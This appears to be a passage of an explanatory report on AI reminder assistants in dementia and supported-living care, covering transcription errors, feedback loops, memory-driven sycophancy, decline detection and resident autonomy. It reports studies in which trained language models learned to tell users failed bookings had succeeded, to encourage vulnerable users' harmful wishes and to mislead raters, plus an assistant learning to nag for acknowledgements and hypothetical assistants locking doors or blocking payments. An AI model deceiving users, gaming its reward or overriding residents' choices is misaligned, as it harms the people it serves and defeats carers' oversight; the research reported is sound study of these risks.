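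Giving the language model a profile of the care worker reduced the share of mixed-up lines to 11%. The profile included details of the worker's family, a pet and signs of exhaustion, so the improvement required more personal data about staff. Dictation avoids these mix-ups because only the nurse speaks. *Voice-Based Structured Nursing Documentation Using Automatic Speech Recognition and Large Language Models* reports a 2.51% frequency of invented content in notes drafted from nurses' dictation, which staff then checked. The two studies measured different errors, so their figures are not directly comparable.

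Staff may also miss errors in a well-written report. During the Austrian trial, a computer ran out of memory before it could transcribe a recording, and the language model wrote a report anyway. The report contained only general statements, such as that the resident had no pain and no change in mood, so staff reading it could have missed a real change in mood that day. The care worker rated its quality four out of five and judged 90% of it usable. Kletter and Koeszegi see these ratings as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output without checking it enough. They add that many care workers write in a second language and may hesitate to change polished text.

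A false record can also suggest a decline that has not happened. Suppose a man receives ten reminders a day and usually acknowledges half of them. One week, he spends three days with his sister, so 30 reminders play in an empty flat. He acknowledges 20 of the other 40. His weekly score falls from 50% to 29% (20 of 70), even though he still acknowledged half of the reminders he could have heard.

A carer who mistakes this for decline might arrange supervision he doesn't need. A carer could also miss a real decline, because his score may stay high if a relative starts tapping "Done" for him while he does less and less for himself. Carers in the Remindful study suggested comparing longer periods and adding an easy way to mark absences. For the man who visited his sister, 20 out of 40 is a fairer score.

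Mistakes in the record matter more if it reaches a doctor. MIT Media Lab proposes that MemPal could give doctors reports on a person's activities and memory decline. The camera misses some actions, so a report based only on what it recorded could make someone seem forgetful when the camera was badly positioned. Lai and Mihailidis kept automated claims about decline out of their reports. They recommend that such systems show uncertainty instead of treating responses as direct evidence of what someone did.

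### Wording that leaves room for doubt

An assistant can avoid some false prompts by stating only what it has detected and suggesting a way to find out the rest.

| What the assistant has detected | Misleading wording | More careful wording |
|---|---|---|
| The tablet cupboard opened at 7:55 | "You've taken your tablets." | "The tablet cupboard opened at 7:55. I don't know if you took your tablets. Please check your pill box." |
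| No movement in the kitchen by 8:30 | "You haven't taken your tablets." | "It's half past eight. Please check your pill box." |
| A tap on "Done" at 8:32 | "You took your tablets at 8:32." | "You pressed 'Done' at 8:32. Please check that your pill box is empty for this morning." |
| The bathroom sensor is offline | "You haven't washed." | Nothing to the resident, and a message to the carer about the sensor |

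MemPal replies "I'm not sure" when it can't locate an object. *REMORA* declines to answer if it has no supporting record, and it also gives the time and conversation each answer came from. Its designers plan to count wrong answers and wrong refusals separately because the two have different consequences, but they had not measured either by November 2026.

Citing the source of a prompt helps only if the source is accurate. In *REMORA*'s tests, adding loud background noise to clear recordings raised the word error rate from 5.7% to 10.6%. Nearly all the errors replaced one word with another, so the transcript had no gaps to warn a reader. If "fifteen" became "fifty" in a doctor's instructions, the assistant could cite the passage accurately and still give the wrong number, and a resident who checked the transcript would see the same wrong number there.

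The main objection to careful wording is that it may confuse the people it is meant to protect. A resident with dementia who hears "The cupboard opened, but I don't know if you took your tablets" has to keep two possibilities in mind and work out which is true. She may remember only the word "tablets" and take another dose. In the pilot of *REMORA*, ten people with memory difficulties found short answers easier to use than long ones, and the iPad experiments by Cannings and colleagues support simple spoken instructions. An uncertain prompt could also worry someone who would have been content with a plain reminder.

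This objection justifies keeping the resident's message short, but not making it false. "Please check your pill box" is shorter than any of the hedged messages and makes no claim about what she has done. The carer can receive the full version, including the sensor reading and the reason for doubt. None of the studies described here compared hedged and plain prompts for people with dementia, so a care provider should try the wording with each resident and observe how she responds.

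Some residents can't tell from a pill box whether they have taken a dose, and some medicines come in bottles that don't show whether a dose is missing. In either case, the assistant should alert a carer and avoid discussing the dose with the resident. It could say, "Anna is coming to help with your tablets", but only after Anna has confirmed that she is on her way.

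## What happens when the assistant learns from behaviour it has shaped?

Once an assistant starts giving prompts, the behavioural history begins to record what the resident does with the assistant talking to her, rather than what she does on her own. A prompt can change when she goes to bed, whether she takes her tablets or which button she taps. The sensors add the changed behaviour to the history, and the assistant bases its next prompts on it. This loop can lead to prompts that the resident doesn't want or need, even if every sensor works and every label is right.

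### Predictions that change what they predict

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that influence their own outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives two examples. If a video site predicts that someone will like a video and displays it prominently, that person is more likely to watch it, so the prediction helps make itself true. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, drivers switch to it and the prediction becomes false.

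Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data stay the same whatever the model predicts. It looks for the settings, θ, that give the smallest average error, or risk, on some data D. In performative prediction, the data depend on the model in use, so D becomes D(θ). The quantity to minimise is then the performative risk:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

Performative risk is a model's average error on the behaviour that people show while the model is in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that a model can reduce this error by learning to fit current behaviour better, or by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a resident becomes very easy to predict if she does everything when the speaker tells her to.

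Suppose a care-home resident would, without prompting, choose to go to bed at 10:30 p.m. Each month, the assistant relearns her usual bedtime from the previous month's records. Each evening, ten minutes before that time, it sends a message suggesting that she get ready for bed. She responds by going to bed between 10:30 and the time of the message.

| How far she moves towards the message | Bedtime in the first month | Bedtime after a year | Final bedtime |
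|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 10:30 | 10:30 | 10:30 |
| Halfway | 10:25 | 10:20 | 10:20 |
| 90% of the way | 10:21 | 9:25 | 9:00 |

If she moves a fraction a of the way, her bedtime eventually becomes 10a / (1 − a) minutes earlier. With a = 0.9, that is 90 minutes. A real resident might resist long before 9:00, but someone used to following staff instructions might not.

The final bedtimes are what Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call stable points. At a stable point, the model fits the data it helped to create, so retraining leaves it unchanged. They present a theorem that retraining reaches such a point if ε < γ/β. Here ε measures how strongly behaviour responds to the model, while γ and β depend on how the designers measure error. In the bedtime example with squared error, the condition is that a is less than 1. If the resident always went to bed exactly when the message came, her bedtime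 would move ten minutes earlier every month and never settle.

Once the resident goes to bed at 9:00, the assistant's prediction is perfect, so an accuracy test would reveal no problem. More generally, Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, regardless of how the predictions affect them, but that these accurate predictions are often undesirable.

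Some predictions are useful because they prevent what they predict. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of predicting an illness in time to prevent it, and a reminder about tablets works the same way. Suppose that when the kitchen is quiet at 8:30, the resident forgets her tablets on 40% of mornings without a reminder and on 5% with one. The assistant reminds her whenever it estimates the chance that she will forget at more than 17%, the threshold in the earlier example.

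The assistant first estimates a 40% chance that she will forget her tablets, so it reminds her. After it retrains on mornings with reminders, the estimate falls to 5% and the reminders stop. She then forgets her tablets on 40% of mornings until the next retraining starts the reminders again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a result from the 1950s that at least one public prediction will come true if the outcome varies continuously with the prediction. Here the outcome jumps at 17%, the threshold for reminders, so no estimate comes true. The assistant could avoid this cycle by recording which mornings included a reminder and separately estimating the risk of her forgetting without one.

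### Rewarding the tap instead of the task

An assistant can also learn the wrong way to prompt. Suppose it can either give one gentle prompt or repeat the prompt until the resident responds. The table shows invented results for 100 reminders of each kind.

| | Acknowledged | Task completed | Acknowledged but not completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One gentle prompt | 65 | 60 | At least 5 |
| Repeated prompts | 90 | 55 | At least 35 |

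When the assistant repeats a prompt, the resident often taps "Done" to stop the noise, then forgets the task. A bandit algorithm rewarded for acknowledgements would learn to repeat prompts, because doing so earns 25 more points per 100 reminders. After only 30 trials of each option, there is about a 99% chance that repeated prompts would have the higher acknowledgement rate.

Adding a small reward for completed tasks would not make the assistant favour the gentle prompt. Repeated prompts produce 25 more acknowledgements but five fewer completed tasks, so the gentle prompt would score higher only if the reward for a completed task were more than five times the reward for an acknowledgement.

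The resident could then strengthen the assistant's habit of repeating prompts by ignoring the first one once she learns that more will follow. If her acknowledgement rate for single prompts fell from 65% to 45%, the gap between repeated and single prompts would grow from 25 to 45 percentage points. The history would seem to show that she needs repeated prompts, although the assistant had taught her to wait for them.

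This example fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) argues that performative prediction is more than a new name for this law. In the bedtime example, the resident's bedtime changes even though nobody rewards the assistant for making it earlier.

### Learning who is easiest to influence

A language model trained on people's reactions can do more than repeat itself. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

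In one test, the model had to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool failed. The users could not see the failure and tended to give poor ratings when the model mentioned it. During training, the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Using a resident's tap on "Done" as a reward has the same weakness, since the tap depends on what she can see and remember.

In another test, simulated users talked to the model about problems such as drug use. Most rewarded sound advice, but 2% rewarded the model for encouraging their harmful wishes. The background descriptions of this 2% implied that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage these users while still giving the others appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues report that this also happened when the users were not described as gullible. In a housing scheme with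 50 residents, 2% is one person, whose experience would barely affect the average satisfaction score.

Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on general safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data stopped the lies about bookings, but the first model then learned to discourage people from booking at all.

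The main objection to the experiment is that it had no real users. Williams and colleagues respond that a small minority of people who reward bad answers would be enough. They also cite another study from the same period that found milder effects with real people. In that study, models trained on human ratings learned to mislead their raters about factual and coding questions.

*LLM Hypnosis* (2025) showed that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users could make a model give other users false information. It also notes that OpenAI had disclosed problems with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with people or flatter them at the expense of accuracy. If a care home trains one assistant on everyone's responses, a few residents' taps might likewise change what their neighbours hear, even if nobody means any harm.

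*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) cites later studies in which optimising a reward too far, or giving the model personal context, increased agreement. It also describes remedies that either change how the model generates an answer or retrain it. Neither kind removes a mistaken belief that the assistant has already stored about a resident.

### When a memory outlives its reason

Suppose a man with a chest infection tells his assistant in January that he would rather not go to Friday's lunch club. The assistant stores "prefers to stay at home" and stops reminding him about the club. By March he is well, but he still stays in because he relied on the reminder to know when it was Friday. Each week the door sensor data seem to confirm his preference. Although every record is accurate, the assistant has changed his behaviour by stopping the reminders.

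In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how stored memories affect answers. They gave 18 language models lists of memories about invented users, followed by a question. In 200 tests, the model was supposed to answer objectively, whatever the user believed. In another 200, some memories came from an unrelated part of the user's life, such as schooling when the question was about health.

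The median failure rate was 97.8% in the first group of tests, where models bent their answers to agree with the user, and 53% in the second, where irrelevant memories influenced the answer. GPT-5.2 did best in the first group but still failed 59% of those tests. Switching off the memories substantially reduced agreement, so the models' general tendency to please people does not explain all of it.

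These error rates don't represent everyday use, because Pulipaka and colleagues searched for cases that were likely to cause failures, asked each question three times and counted a single bad answer as a failure. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tests covered answers to questions, not unrequested prompts. Even so, the results suggest a risk for a resident who believes her tablets are making her ill. If she asks whether she can skip one, an assistant that has stored this belief may agree with her when it should refer her to a nurse.

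A strict filter that gave the model only memories closely matching the question reduced failures from agreement from 88% to 14%. But it raised failures to use a helpful memory from 20% to 97%, which would be unacceptable if that memory were an allergy. Telling models to judge each memory's relevance and never treat a user's opinions as facts gave the best balance between the two kinds of failure.

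More recent benchmarks look at this choice in more detail. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) tests whether an assistant correctly ignores a memory, limits its influence, updates it or uses it. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) aims to make memory search more trustworthy and checks that useful memories still get through. For the man who missed the lunch club, the right choice would be to update the memory, most simply by asking him again once he is well.

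### How slow changes and successful prompts hide decline

An assistant that keeps updating what it treats as normal for a resident can adapt to a problem that it should report. Suppose a woman has breakfast at 8:00 every day, then starts having it three minutes later each day because she is sleeping badly. The assistant compares each breakfast with the average time over the previous 28 days and alerts a carer if the gap reaches 60 minutes. After 40 days she is having breakfast at 10:00, but the gap has never exceeded 43.5 minutes, so the assistant has not alerted the carer.

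| Days since the change began | Breakfast | Average of the previous 28 days | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8:30 | 8:05 | 25 minutes |
| 20 | 9:00 | 8:20 | 40 minutes |
| 28 | 9:24 | 8:40 | 44 minutes |
| 40 | 10:00 | 9:16 | 44 minutes |

The days in the average are between 1 and 28 days old, or 14.5 days on average. At three minutes a day, the average therefore lags by 3 × 14.5 = 43.5 minutes, so the alert never fires, even though breakfast is two hours late after 40 days. It would miss any steady change slower than about 4.1 minutes a day, however long the change continued. An alert that compared breakfast with the original 8:00 would fire on day 20.

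If the assistant also uses the average to time its breakfast prompt, the prompt will have moved from 8:00 to 9:16 by day 40 and may then reinforce the later breakfasts. The change could be harmless, since she may enjoy sleeping in, but a carer has to notice it before asking her about it.

Successful prompts can hide a change in a resident's behaviour even when it is compared with a fixed baseline. Suppose a resident remembers her tablets unaided on 80 of 100 mornings at the start of the year, but on only 40 of 100 by the end. If the assistant prompts her each time she forgets, and the prompt works 90% of the time, she takes her tablets on 98 of 100 mornings at the start and 94 of 100 at the end.

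| Per 100 mornings | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered without a prompt | 80 | 40 |
| Prompts given | 20 | 60 |
| Tablets taken after a prompt | 18 | 54 |
| Total mornings with tablets taken | 98 | 94 |

A carer who checks only whether she takes her tablets sees a drop of four percentage points, although she now remembers on her own half as often as before. The number of prompts is a much better warning sign, because it has tripled. But if the assistant prompts her before she has had a chance to remember, as Holder and Cook's usually would, it prompts her almost every morning all year, and the carer can't detect the decline from the number of prompts either.

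In the COACH handwashing trial, one 92-year-old resident needed human help only when the system was off, so records from washes with the system on would not have shown her difficulty. The trial was too short to show whether prompts could hide a decline over months.

### Can reminder logs reveal decline?

Developers hope the same records can provide an early warning. *Anomaly Detection Technologies for Dementia Care*, a review, lists early detection of dementia as one of the main goals of systems that look for unusual behaviour. Gibietz, Helmer and colleagues note in *Adaptive system for autoencoder-based anomaly detection in daily routines* that changes such as long periods of inactivity often go unnoticed when older people live alone. An adaptive detector could reduce false alarms by adjusting to a new routine, but it could also adjust to a resident's decline and fail to flag it.

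Sanchez, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring home-based reminder systems for daily routine support*, tried using reminder logs from two people with dementia and their carers to detect anomalies and find better reminder times. They considered the approach promising but called for broader testing, since two households are too few to show how often an unusual pattern means decline.

In *PersonaDrift*, Lai and Mihailidis (2025) simulated changes with a known start date. They invented eight people, based on interviews about real people with dementia, and generated 60 days of replies to reminders for each. They then made some replies gradually flatter in tone or less relevant to the reminder.

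One detection method, CUSUM, took each person's first ten replies as a fixed baseline and added up later departures from it. Another, EWMA, gave more weight to recent replies. For detecting flatter replies, CUSUM had an average F1 score of 0.98 across the eight people and three speeds of change, compared with 0.49 for EWMA. This supports using a fixed baseline, although the methods also differ in other ways.

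Replies that drifted off topic were harder to detect. A version of CUSUM never scored above 0.3 for seven of the eight people. Models trained on labelled examples of each person's own normal and off-topic replies scored at least 0.94, but a real household would not have examples of a resident's decline before the decline began. Models trained on the other seven people's replies scored as low as 0.39 for one expressive user.

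Even the slowest changes in *PersonaDrift* took only 15 to 20 days, whereas dementia usually progresses over months or years. The simulated people did not change their behaviour in response to the assistant, so the test can't show whether a system would detect a decline masked by prompts. TDRA's *Testing a New Reminder Application for People Living with Dementia* describes a Toronto study of an app that combines reminders with personalised anomaly detection and sends alerts to carers. Studies like this could show whether the alerts are useful in real homes, where holidays and faulty tablets also cause unusual weeks.

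### Which effects have appeared in real care?

| Effect | Seen in homes or care facilities | Seen in simulations or invented cases |
|---|---|---|
| A resident acknowledges tasks without completing them | Yes, in one of the two Remindful homes | Not needed |
| Prompts hide a difficulty | Yes, briefly, in the COACH trial | A year-long decline, in the tablet example |
| An assistant learns to nag | No | The acknowledgement example |
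| A model treats easily influenced people differently | No | Williams and colleagues' simulated users |
| Stored memories cause too much agreement | No | Pulipaka and colleagues' invented users |
| A routine moves as the assistant relearns it | No | The bedtime example |

A "no" means only that the studies described here did not observe the effect in care. They had little chance to, because residents have tried few assistants that learn from their behaviour, and the COACH trial was short. As assistants that keep learning enter people's homes, these loops will have more time to develop.

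### Breaking the loop

Designers can start by recording whether a prompt came before each action. The assistant can then estimate what the resident does without prompting, but it needs some unprompted occasions to learn from. One way to create these is to randomly withhold a few low-risk prompts. There are four other main remedies, each with a drawback.

In the breakfast example, a fixed baseline would have alerted the carer on day 20. But a baseline taken from the first few weeks may not reflect normal life. Lai and Mihailidis warn that early data from a new reminder system may reflect poor set-up as much as the person's behaviour. A fixed baseline also keeps producing alerts after a harmless change, such as a new day-centre timetable. A sensible compromise is to use recent behaviour for timing prompts and a fixed baseline for alerts, with a carer resetting the baseline when the reason for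 a change is known. If the carer resets it every month without asking why the routine has changed, it will work much like a rolling average.

**Rewards for verified outcomes.** Lai, Black and colleagues (*Caregiver-in-the-Loop AI*, 2025) explored using follow-up questions to check whether someone had completed a task. Two people who had cared for relatives with dementia advised them to ask about things the person could see. "How many pills are left in your morning pillbox?" is better than "Have you taken your pills?" because the person can look instead of trying to remember. In the proposed design, carers can approve or rewrite each question.

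Lai and colleagues tested the idea on 64 past reminders from two households, leaving out any about medication. GPT-4 wrote both the questions and the simulated answers, then rated how concerned a carer should be. It was particularly accurate for safety tasks, but no person with dementia answered any of the questions. An assistant rewarded for reassuring answers might also learn to ask questions that produce them. Basing the reward on a carer's own check of the pill box would be safer.

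Even with perfect verification, correcting an assistant that nags would take a long time. In the acknowledgement example, repeated prompts reduce completion from 60% to 55%. By a standard calculation, an 80% chance of detecting this difference would require about 1,500 reminders of each kind. At three reminders a day, collecting that much data from one resident would take almost three years.

**Limits on what may adapt.** Because the evidence builds up so slowly, a provider should forbid some changes from the start. It could cap the number of repeats, or stop the assistant moving a prompt more than 15 minutes from the time agreed with the resident. In the bedtime example, the 15-minute limit would stop the message coming before 10:05, so even a resident who moved 90% of the way towards it would go to bed at about 10:08 instead of 9:00. A limit can also block a useful change, so a carer should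 be able to approve larger changes after talking to the resident.

The man's wish to avoid the lunch club should expire after a few weeks unless he repeats it, whereas a penicillin allergy should stay on the record until a clinician removes it. But expiry conflicts with the need for a baseline. If the assistant deletes everything older than 28 days, nobody can see that breakfast used to be at 8:00.

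An assistant can stop using a memory without deleting it. Li's User as Code system keeps a dated list of facts that it never overwrites, and periodically rebuilds its current picture of the person from the full list. In Li's tests, this approach scored 12.3 percentage points higher on recall than one that continually rewrote the picture. Keeping every fact for ever would be hard to justify in someone's home, but a baseline needs little data. A line such as "March: breakfast usually between 7:50 and 8:10, without prompts" would be enough to reveal the later change, and the provider could delete the sensor events behind it.

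## When does anticipating a need become deciding for someone?

An assistant can be right about what a resident needs and still make a decision that should be hers. Suppose the kitchen sensors correctly indicate that she hasn't had lunch. The assistant could mention the soup in the fridge and let her decide what to do, but if it ordered a meal and charged it to her card, it would be making that decision for her.

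### From informing to acting

The table shows how an assistant could take over more and more of three everyday decisions.

| Step | Eating | Spending | Going out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informing | "There's soup in the fridge." | "You have £22 left this week." | "It's raining." |
| Reminding | "It's one o'clock, your usual lunchtime." | "You wanted to pay the window cleaner today." | "Your lunch club starts at twelve." |
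| Urging | "You really should eat. You had no breakfast either." | "That's your third coat this year. Are you sure?" | "Your daughter would be so pleased if you went for a walk." |
| Withholding options | It reads her the menu but leaves out the puddings | It stops mentioning sales at her favourite shop | It doesn't tell her about a coach trip that might tire her |
| Acting | It orders her a meal | It blocks a payment to her niece | It locks the front door |

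Anticipating a need usually becomes deciding for the resident when the assistant withholds an option, because she can't object to something she doesn't know has happened. If it only informs, reminds or urges, she knows she has a choice and can say no, although a tired or anxious person may give in to urging.

The steps are only a rough guide. If she has asked the assistant to order her shopping every Thursday, it is carrying out her decision when it places the order. Even a mild reminder can amount to deciding for her if she takes every message as an instruction from staff, as in the bedtime example. It also matters whether she can undo the result. She can put an unwanted meal in the fridge, but she could die in a fire if the assistant has locked the front door.

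An assistant can also narrow a resident's options by accident. London, Razin and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Issues in Near-Future Socially Supportive Smart Assistants for Older Adults*, analyse assistants that would offer unrequested help to people with mild cognitive impairment. They note that software can more easily follow a professional who speaks slowly and clearly than a conversation at a crowded party. Such an assistant might reliably remind a woman about the dentist but miss a friend's invitation to supper, and over time she would go to more appointments and fewer suppers with friends. London and colleagues call this unintended but undue influence. They suggest checking periodically whether the activities the assistant supports are the ones the person values most.

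Even summarising a conversation requires judgement about what someone has decided. In an example from London and colleagues, a doctor has urged a patient, Ann, at several visits to see a dietitian. When the doctor brings up sweets again, Ann replies, "What do I have to lose?" She has agreed to go, but an assistant that records only her literal words would miss it. Conversely, an assistant that mistook a polite reply for agreement might overreach by booking the dietitian and taking puddings off the menu.

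### Whose goals does a prompt serve?

Suppose a care home's assistant learns that if it prompts a resident to use the toilet at 8:45 p.m., she is less likely to call the night staff, who start at nine. The prompt may spare her an accident, but it may also interrupt the one television programme she looks forward to all week. Nobody keeps track of the programmes she misses, although the provider can count her calls.

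London and colleagues argue that anyone who provides this kind of assistance has a fiduciary duty, meaning they must put the recipient's interests ahead of their own, as a doctor should. They give three reasons: the help involves sensitive parts of the recipient's life, the recipient could be harmed by relying on it, and the recipient can't realistically check what the provider is doing. An assistant that ordered groceries only from its maker's business partners would fail this standard, even if the food always arrived on time.

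Their analysis covers people who buy and operate their own assistant, and leaves assistants installed by relatives or carers for later work. In supervised living, someone else often buys and operates the assistant. The argument for a fiduciary duty seems stronger there, since the resident may never see the settings.

Money creates some of the conflicts. Perry, Beyer and Holm note in *Assistive technology, telecare and people with intellectual disabilities* (2009) that services were turning to telecare, or remote support through devices in the home, because demand was growing while resources stayed flat or shrank. Clausen describes similar pressures in the United States in an article for the disability organisation CQL. Remote support costs much less than staff in the home, and a 2017 survey put average annual turnover among support workers at 44%. In Ohio, technology had become the first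 option for people seeking services, ahead of staff.

Remote support can still be a good choice. Pat O'Neil, a Tennessee man who has a medication dispenser and gets reminders from an Amazon Echo, told Clausen that he wanted to stay independent for as long as possible and also be safe. But Carli Friedman, CQL's research director, who wrote the article's section on ethics, says other people have found such devices stigmatising or have not wanted anyone to watch them. She recommends a checklist covering who really benefits from a device, whose definition of benefit applies, and what the real alternative is. A spoken reminder about tablets looks good compared with no help, but less good than a carer who brings the tablets and stays for a cup of tea.

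Carers' interests matter too. One woman of 76 who supports her husband wanted an affordable system to take over some of the work so that they could "go to the movies or something like that". She was one of 34 people interviewed for *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) about how far an assistant should go. Sixteen were older adults who considered themselves healthy, and the rest were nine pairs of an older adult with memory problems and a family carer. Most participants had low incomes. The researchers showed them storyboards about a household "bot", a word that people with memory problems found less off-putting than "AI" or "agent".

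Each group wanted someone different in charge. The healthy older adults generally wanted a bot that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Carers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for what happened. People with memory problems wanted the bot to take a more active part and to speak for them when they no longer could. One 70-year-old woman thought her legal paperwork should include the bot, along with instructions about how she wanted to live her last days.

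These wishes can conflict. A resident may want an advocate because she doubts that her relatives will do what she would have wanted. One participant described a friend whose son and lawyer had changed her will without asking her. The friend was afraid to find a new lawyer in case her son stopped loving her. The participant thought an assistant could take the friend's side without the son suspecting it of having a rival's motives.

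That hope depends on the assistant being neutral. An 80-year-old woman called the bot "objective", in contrast to "a son who might be trying to take away your freedom". But if a son chose the assistant and its settings, it may serve his goals while sounding impartial. A mother who trusts it to be objective would then find his influence harder to notice than if he had argued with her himself.

The storyboards show what people think they would accept, which may differ from what they would tolerate at home. Chang, Reig and colleagues recruited mostly through senior centres, and all participants were well enough to consent. Only one reported a diagnosis of mild cognitive impairment. A care-home resident who finds the front door locked might react differently from someone looking at a drawing of a locked door.

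### When a record of reminders becomes evidence

Suppose a man in supported living completes 90% of his daily tasks with prompts. His funder could take this as proof that he needs fewer hours of support, although the prompts may work only because a carer lays out his clothes and fills his pill box. If he later completes fewer tasks, his provider could use the assistant's log to argue that he should move into a care home. Both uses are hypothetical, but neither would require new data, so a log of reminders he agreed to receive could help determine where he lives.

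To offer help at the right time, an assistant may need to predict how fast a resident's abilities will decline, which would be new information even to the resident. London and colleagues describe such a forecast as sensitive medical information that the person may not want to know and probably wouldn't want others to have. ElliQ's software already estimates how well its owner manages daily tasks, although that estimate covers only the present.

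Using the log this way could also make the reminders worse. A 71-year-old woman with memory problems worried that the bot could "rat you out" if her children asked it about her driving. A resident who thinks she could lose her flat over missed tasks has a good reason to tap "Done" even when she hasn't done them. The log would then become less accurate, and an assistant that treated the tap as proof would stop reminding her when she still needed it.

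But a complete ban on reuse would go against what some people want. Many participants with memory problems in Chang, Reig and colleagues' study realised that they might not notice their own decline, and wanted the bot to tell them and their carers about it. A 69-year-old man specified both the problem and who should be told, saying that if he often made mistakes with money, "my children need to know".

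Providers could ask for permission in the same way. A resident might agree to let her daughter know about three missed lunches in a week, but not to let the council see the log when it reviews her funding. If the provider later wants to use the log to plan staffing, it should ask again, subject to the rules on capacity and consent. Totals for the whole building might be enough for that purpose, but they can also mislead, because a night with few calls may mean that residents slept well or that they had given up calling.

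### From messages to purchases

Until recently, an assistant could do little more than suggest that a resident buy something. In September 2026, Meta launched Muse and OpenAI launched Dots, agents for the general public that can offer help without being asked and then carry it out.

OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* says that Dots "find ways to help before you ask". For example, a Dot might detect that a television its user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, and start a refund request once the user approves. Southern (2026) reports in *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* that the research Dots do between conversations is read-only. Users also set rules for what a Dot may do on its own.

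Muse can make suggestions based on a detail a user mentioned only once, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). If users link a ticketing account, it can message them about concerts it predicts they will like and book tickets with one click, according to the Oman Observer's *Meta rolls out AI agent that can send emails and book travel*.

Both agents can therefore suggest a purchase without being asked, but as the companies describe them, neither completes one without approval. Muse checks with the user before it buys anything or sends an email, and keeps a list of everything it has done and plans to do. Dots can make purchases only in the United States so far. According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), the user reviews the items and the total, chooses a card, and approves the payment with a security check such as a fingerprint.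 OpenAI expects users to delegate more over time.

Little is known about how people under care use these agents. Muse is open to adults in the United States, and Dots are available in many countries, so a resident with a phone could sign up, or a relative could do it for her. But both products are less than three months old, and Meta's announcement does not discuss users who need a carer's help to manage an account.

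The approval step protects people who can judge what they are approving. A fingerprint confirms who approved a purchase, but not whether they understood it. Suppose a man with an intellectual disability has £60 a week to spend, and an agent offers him a £45 concert ticket. He taps "yes", and does the same the following week. By then he may be short of money for food, although he approved both purchases. But he may also love concerts and prefer to eat cheaply for a few days, as many people have done.

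Having a carer approve purchases would prevent some mistakes, but the carer would then decide what he may buy. If his sister keeps the phone, the agent treats her as the user, and its suggestions may start to reflect her tastes.

The agent also cannot rely on asking the user whenever something important comes up. London and colleagues point out that an assistant that fails to recognise a commitment will also fail to recognise that it should check with the user. If it checks everything, it uses up the attention and memory it was supposed to spare. For most residents it would be safer to begin with messages only, then allow particular actions one at a time. For example, a woman might let the agent reorder her usual groceries up to £30 a week and review the arrangement with her carer every few months.

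### Three views of a refused shower

Some of the hardest cases involve everyday care rather than money or new technology. A woman with dementia lives in an assisted-living flat. The assistant prompts her to shower at nine o'clock on Tuesdays and Fridays, and for three weeks she has said no each time. The bathroom sensors suggest that she hasn't showered in that time.

Perry, Beyer and Holm discuss the ethics of telecare using a framework of four principles from medical ethics: respecting autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and being fair. In the shower example, respecting autonomy seems to conflict with doing good and avoiding harm. The framework doesn't rank the principles in a fixed order, so people who care about all four can still disagree about what should happen on the next Tuesday.

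Those who put protection first point out that choosing to leave her alone also has consequences. She could develop sore or infected skin, and her friends might start to avoid her. Her refusal may also come from the dementia. She may be frightened of the water, believe that she has already washed, or be unable to work out how to begin. If she has always cared about her appearance, respecting today's "no" could mean neglecting something she values. On this view, the assistant should keep trying and tell someone when it fails.

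In one of Chang, Reig and colleagues' storyboards, a bot tells a daughter that her mother has gone days without bathing. A 20-year-old who supports his mother said this was "kind of a breach" but acceptable because the bot could help. A healthy 79-year-old woman said the term "smart home" made her cringe, because somebody else would be smart enough to get in.

Protection is a weaker argument for more prompts than it seems. The sensors can detect that a resident hasn't used the shower, but not whether she has washed at the sink, as many people did for most of their lives. Until someone checks, it is unclear whether there is any harm to prevent. Reminding her four times a morning may also make her dread the bathroom.

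Defenders of the right to take risks argue that a woman who moves into supervised housing should keep the freedoms everyone else has. A healthy woman of her age can go three weeks without a shower without anyone intervening. They add that institutions tend to be too cautious, because a provider may be blamed for an infection but rarely for leaving a resident no choice in how she lives. If they are right, the assistant should accept her refusal, stop prompting her about showers, and not report the matter to anyone.

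This would at least give her some peace. But it treats "no" as a considered decision to live without showers, when she may only have meant "not now" or "not with that voice talking to me". She could end up sore and isolated because the bathroom was too cold. The case for leaving her alone is also weaker if she can't understand what might happen to her skin, or if a wound is already infected.

The third view is that other people can help to sustain a person's autonomy. A person with dementia may still know what she likes, even if she can no longer plan how to get it. Supporting her means finding out why she refuses. Perhaps she has always had a bath on Sunday evenings, or is afraid of slipping, or doesn't want the young man who works on Fridays to help her. A Sunday bath, a grab rail or a different carer might solve the problem. The assistant could then say on Sunday, "The bathroom's warm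 if you'd like a bath", and say nothing more.

This fits London and colleagues' account of assistance, in which a system helps only if it supports the person's own plans and activities. It also uses what the assistant does well, since the record of refusals could show that she says no at nine in the morning but often runs a tap in the evening. Its weakness is that support can become polite persistence. If carers treat every "no" as a problem to solve, they may keep changing the time, voice and wording until she gives in, which is only a more pleasant way of wearing her down.

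Supported autonomy seems the best starting point here, provided that it takes one limit from the right to take risks and another from protection. The first is a rule for stopping. After two refusals, the assistant should drop the subject and ask a carer to visit. If the carer finds that the resident is washing at the sink and doesn't want a shower, the prompts should end. The second is a duty to act on real harm. If the carer sees broken skin, a nurse should assess it, and any decision to wash the resident against her will should go through the people legally responsible for it. The assistant should never make that decision or try to get the same result by prompting her more insistently.

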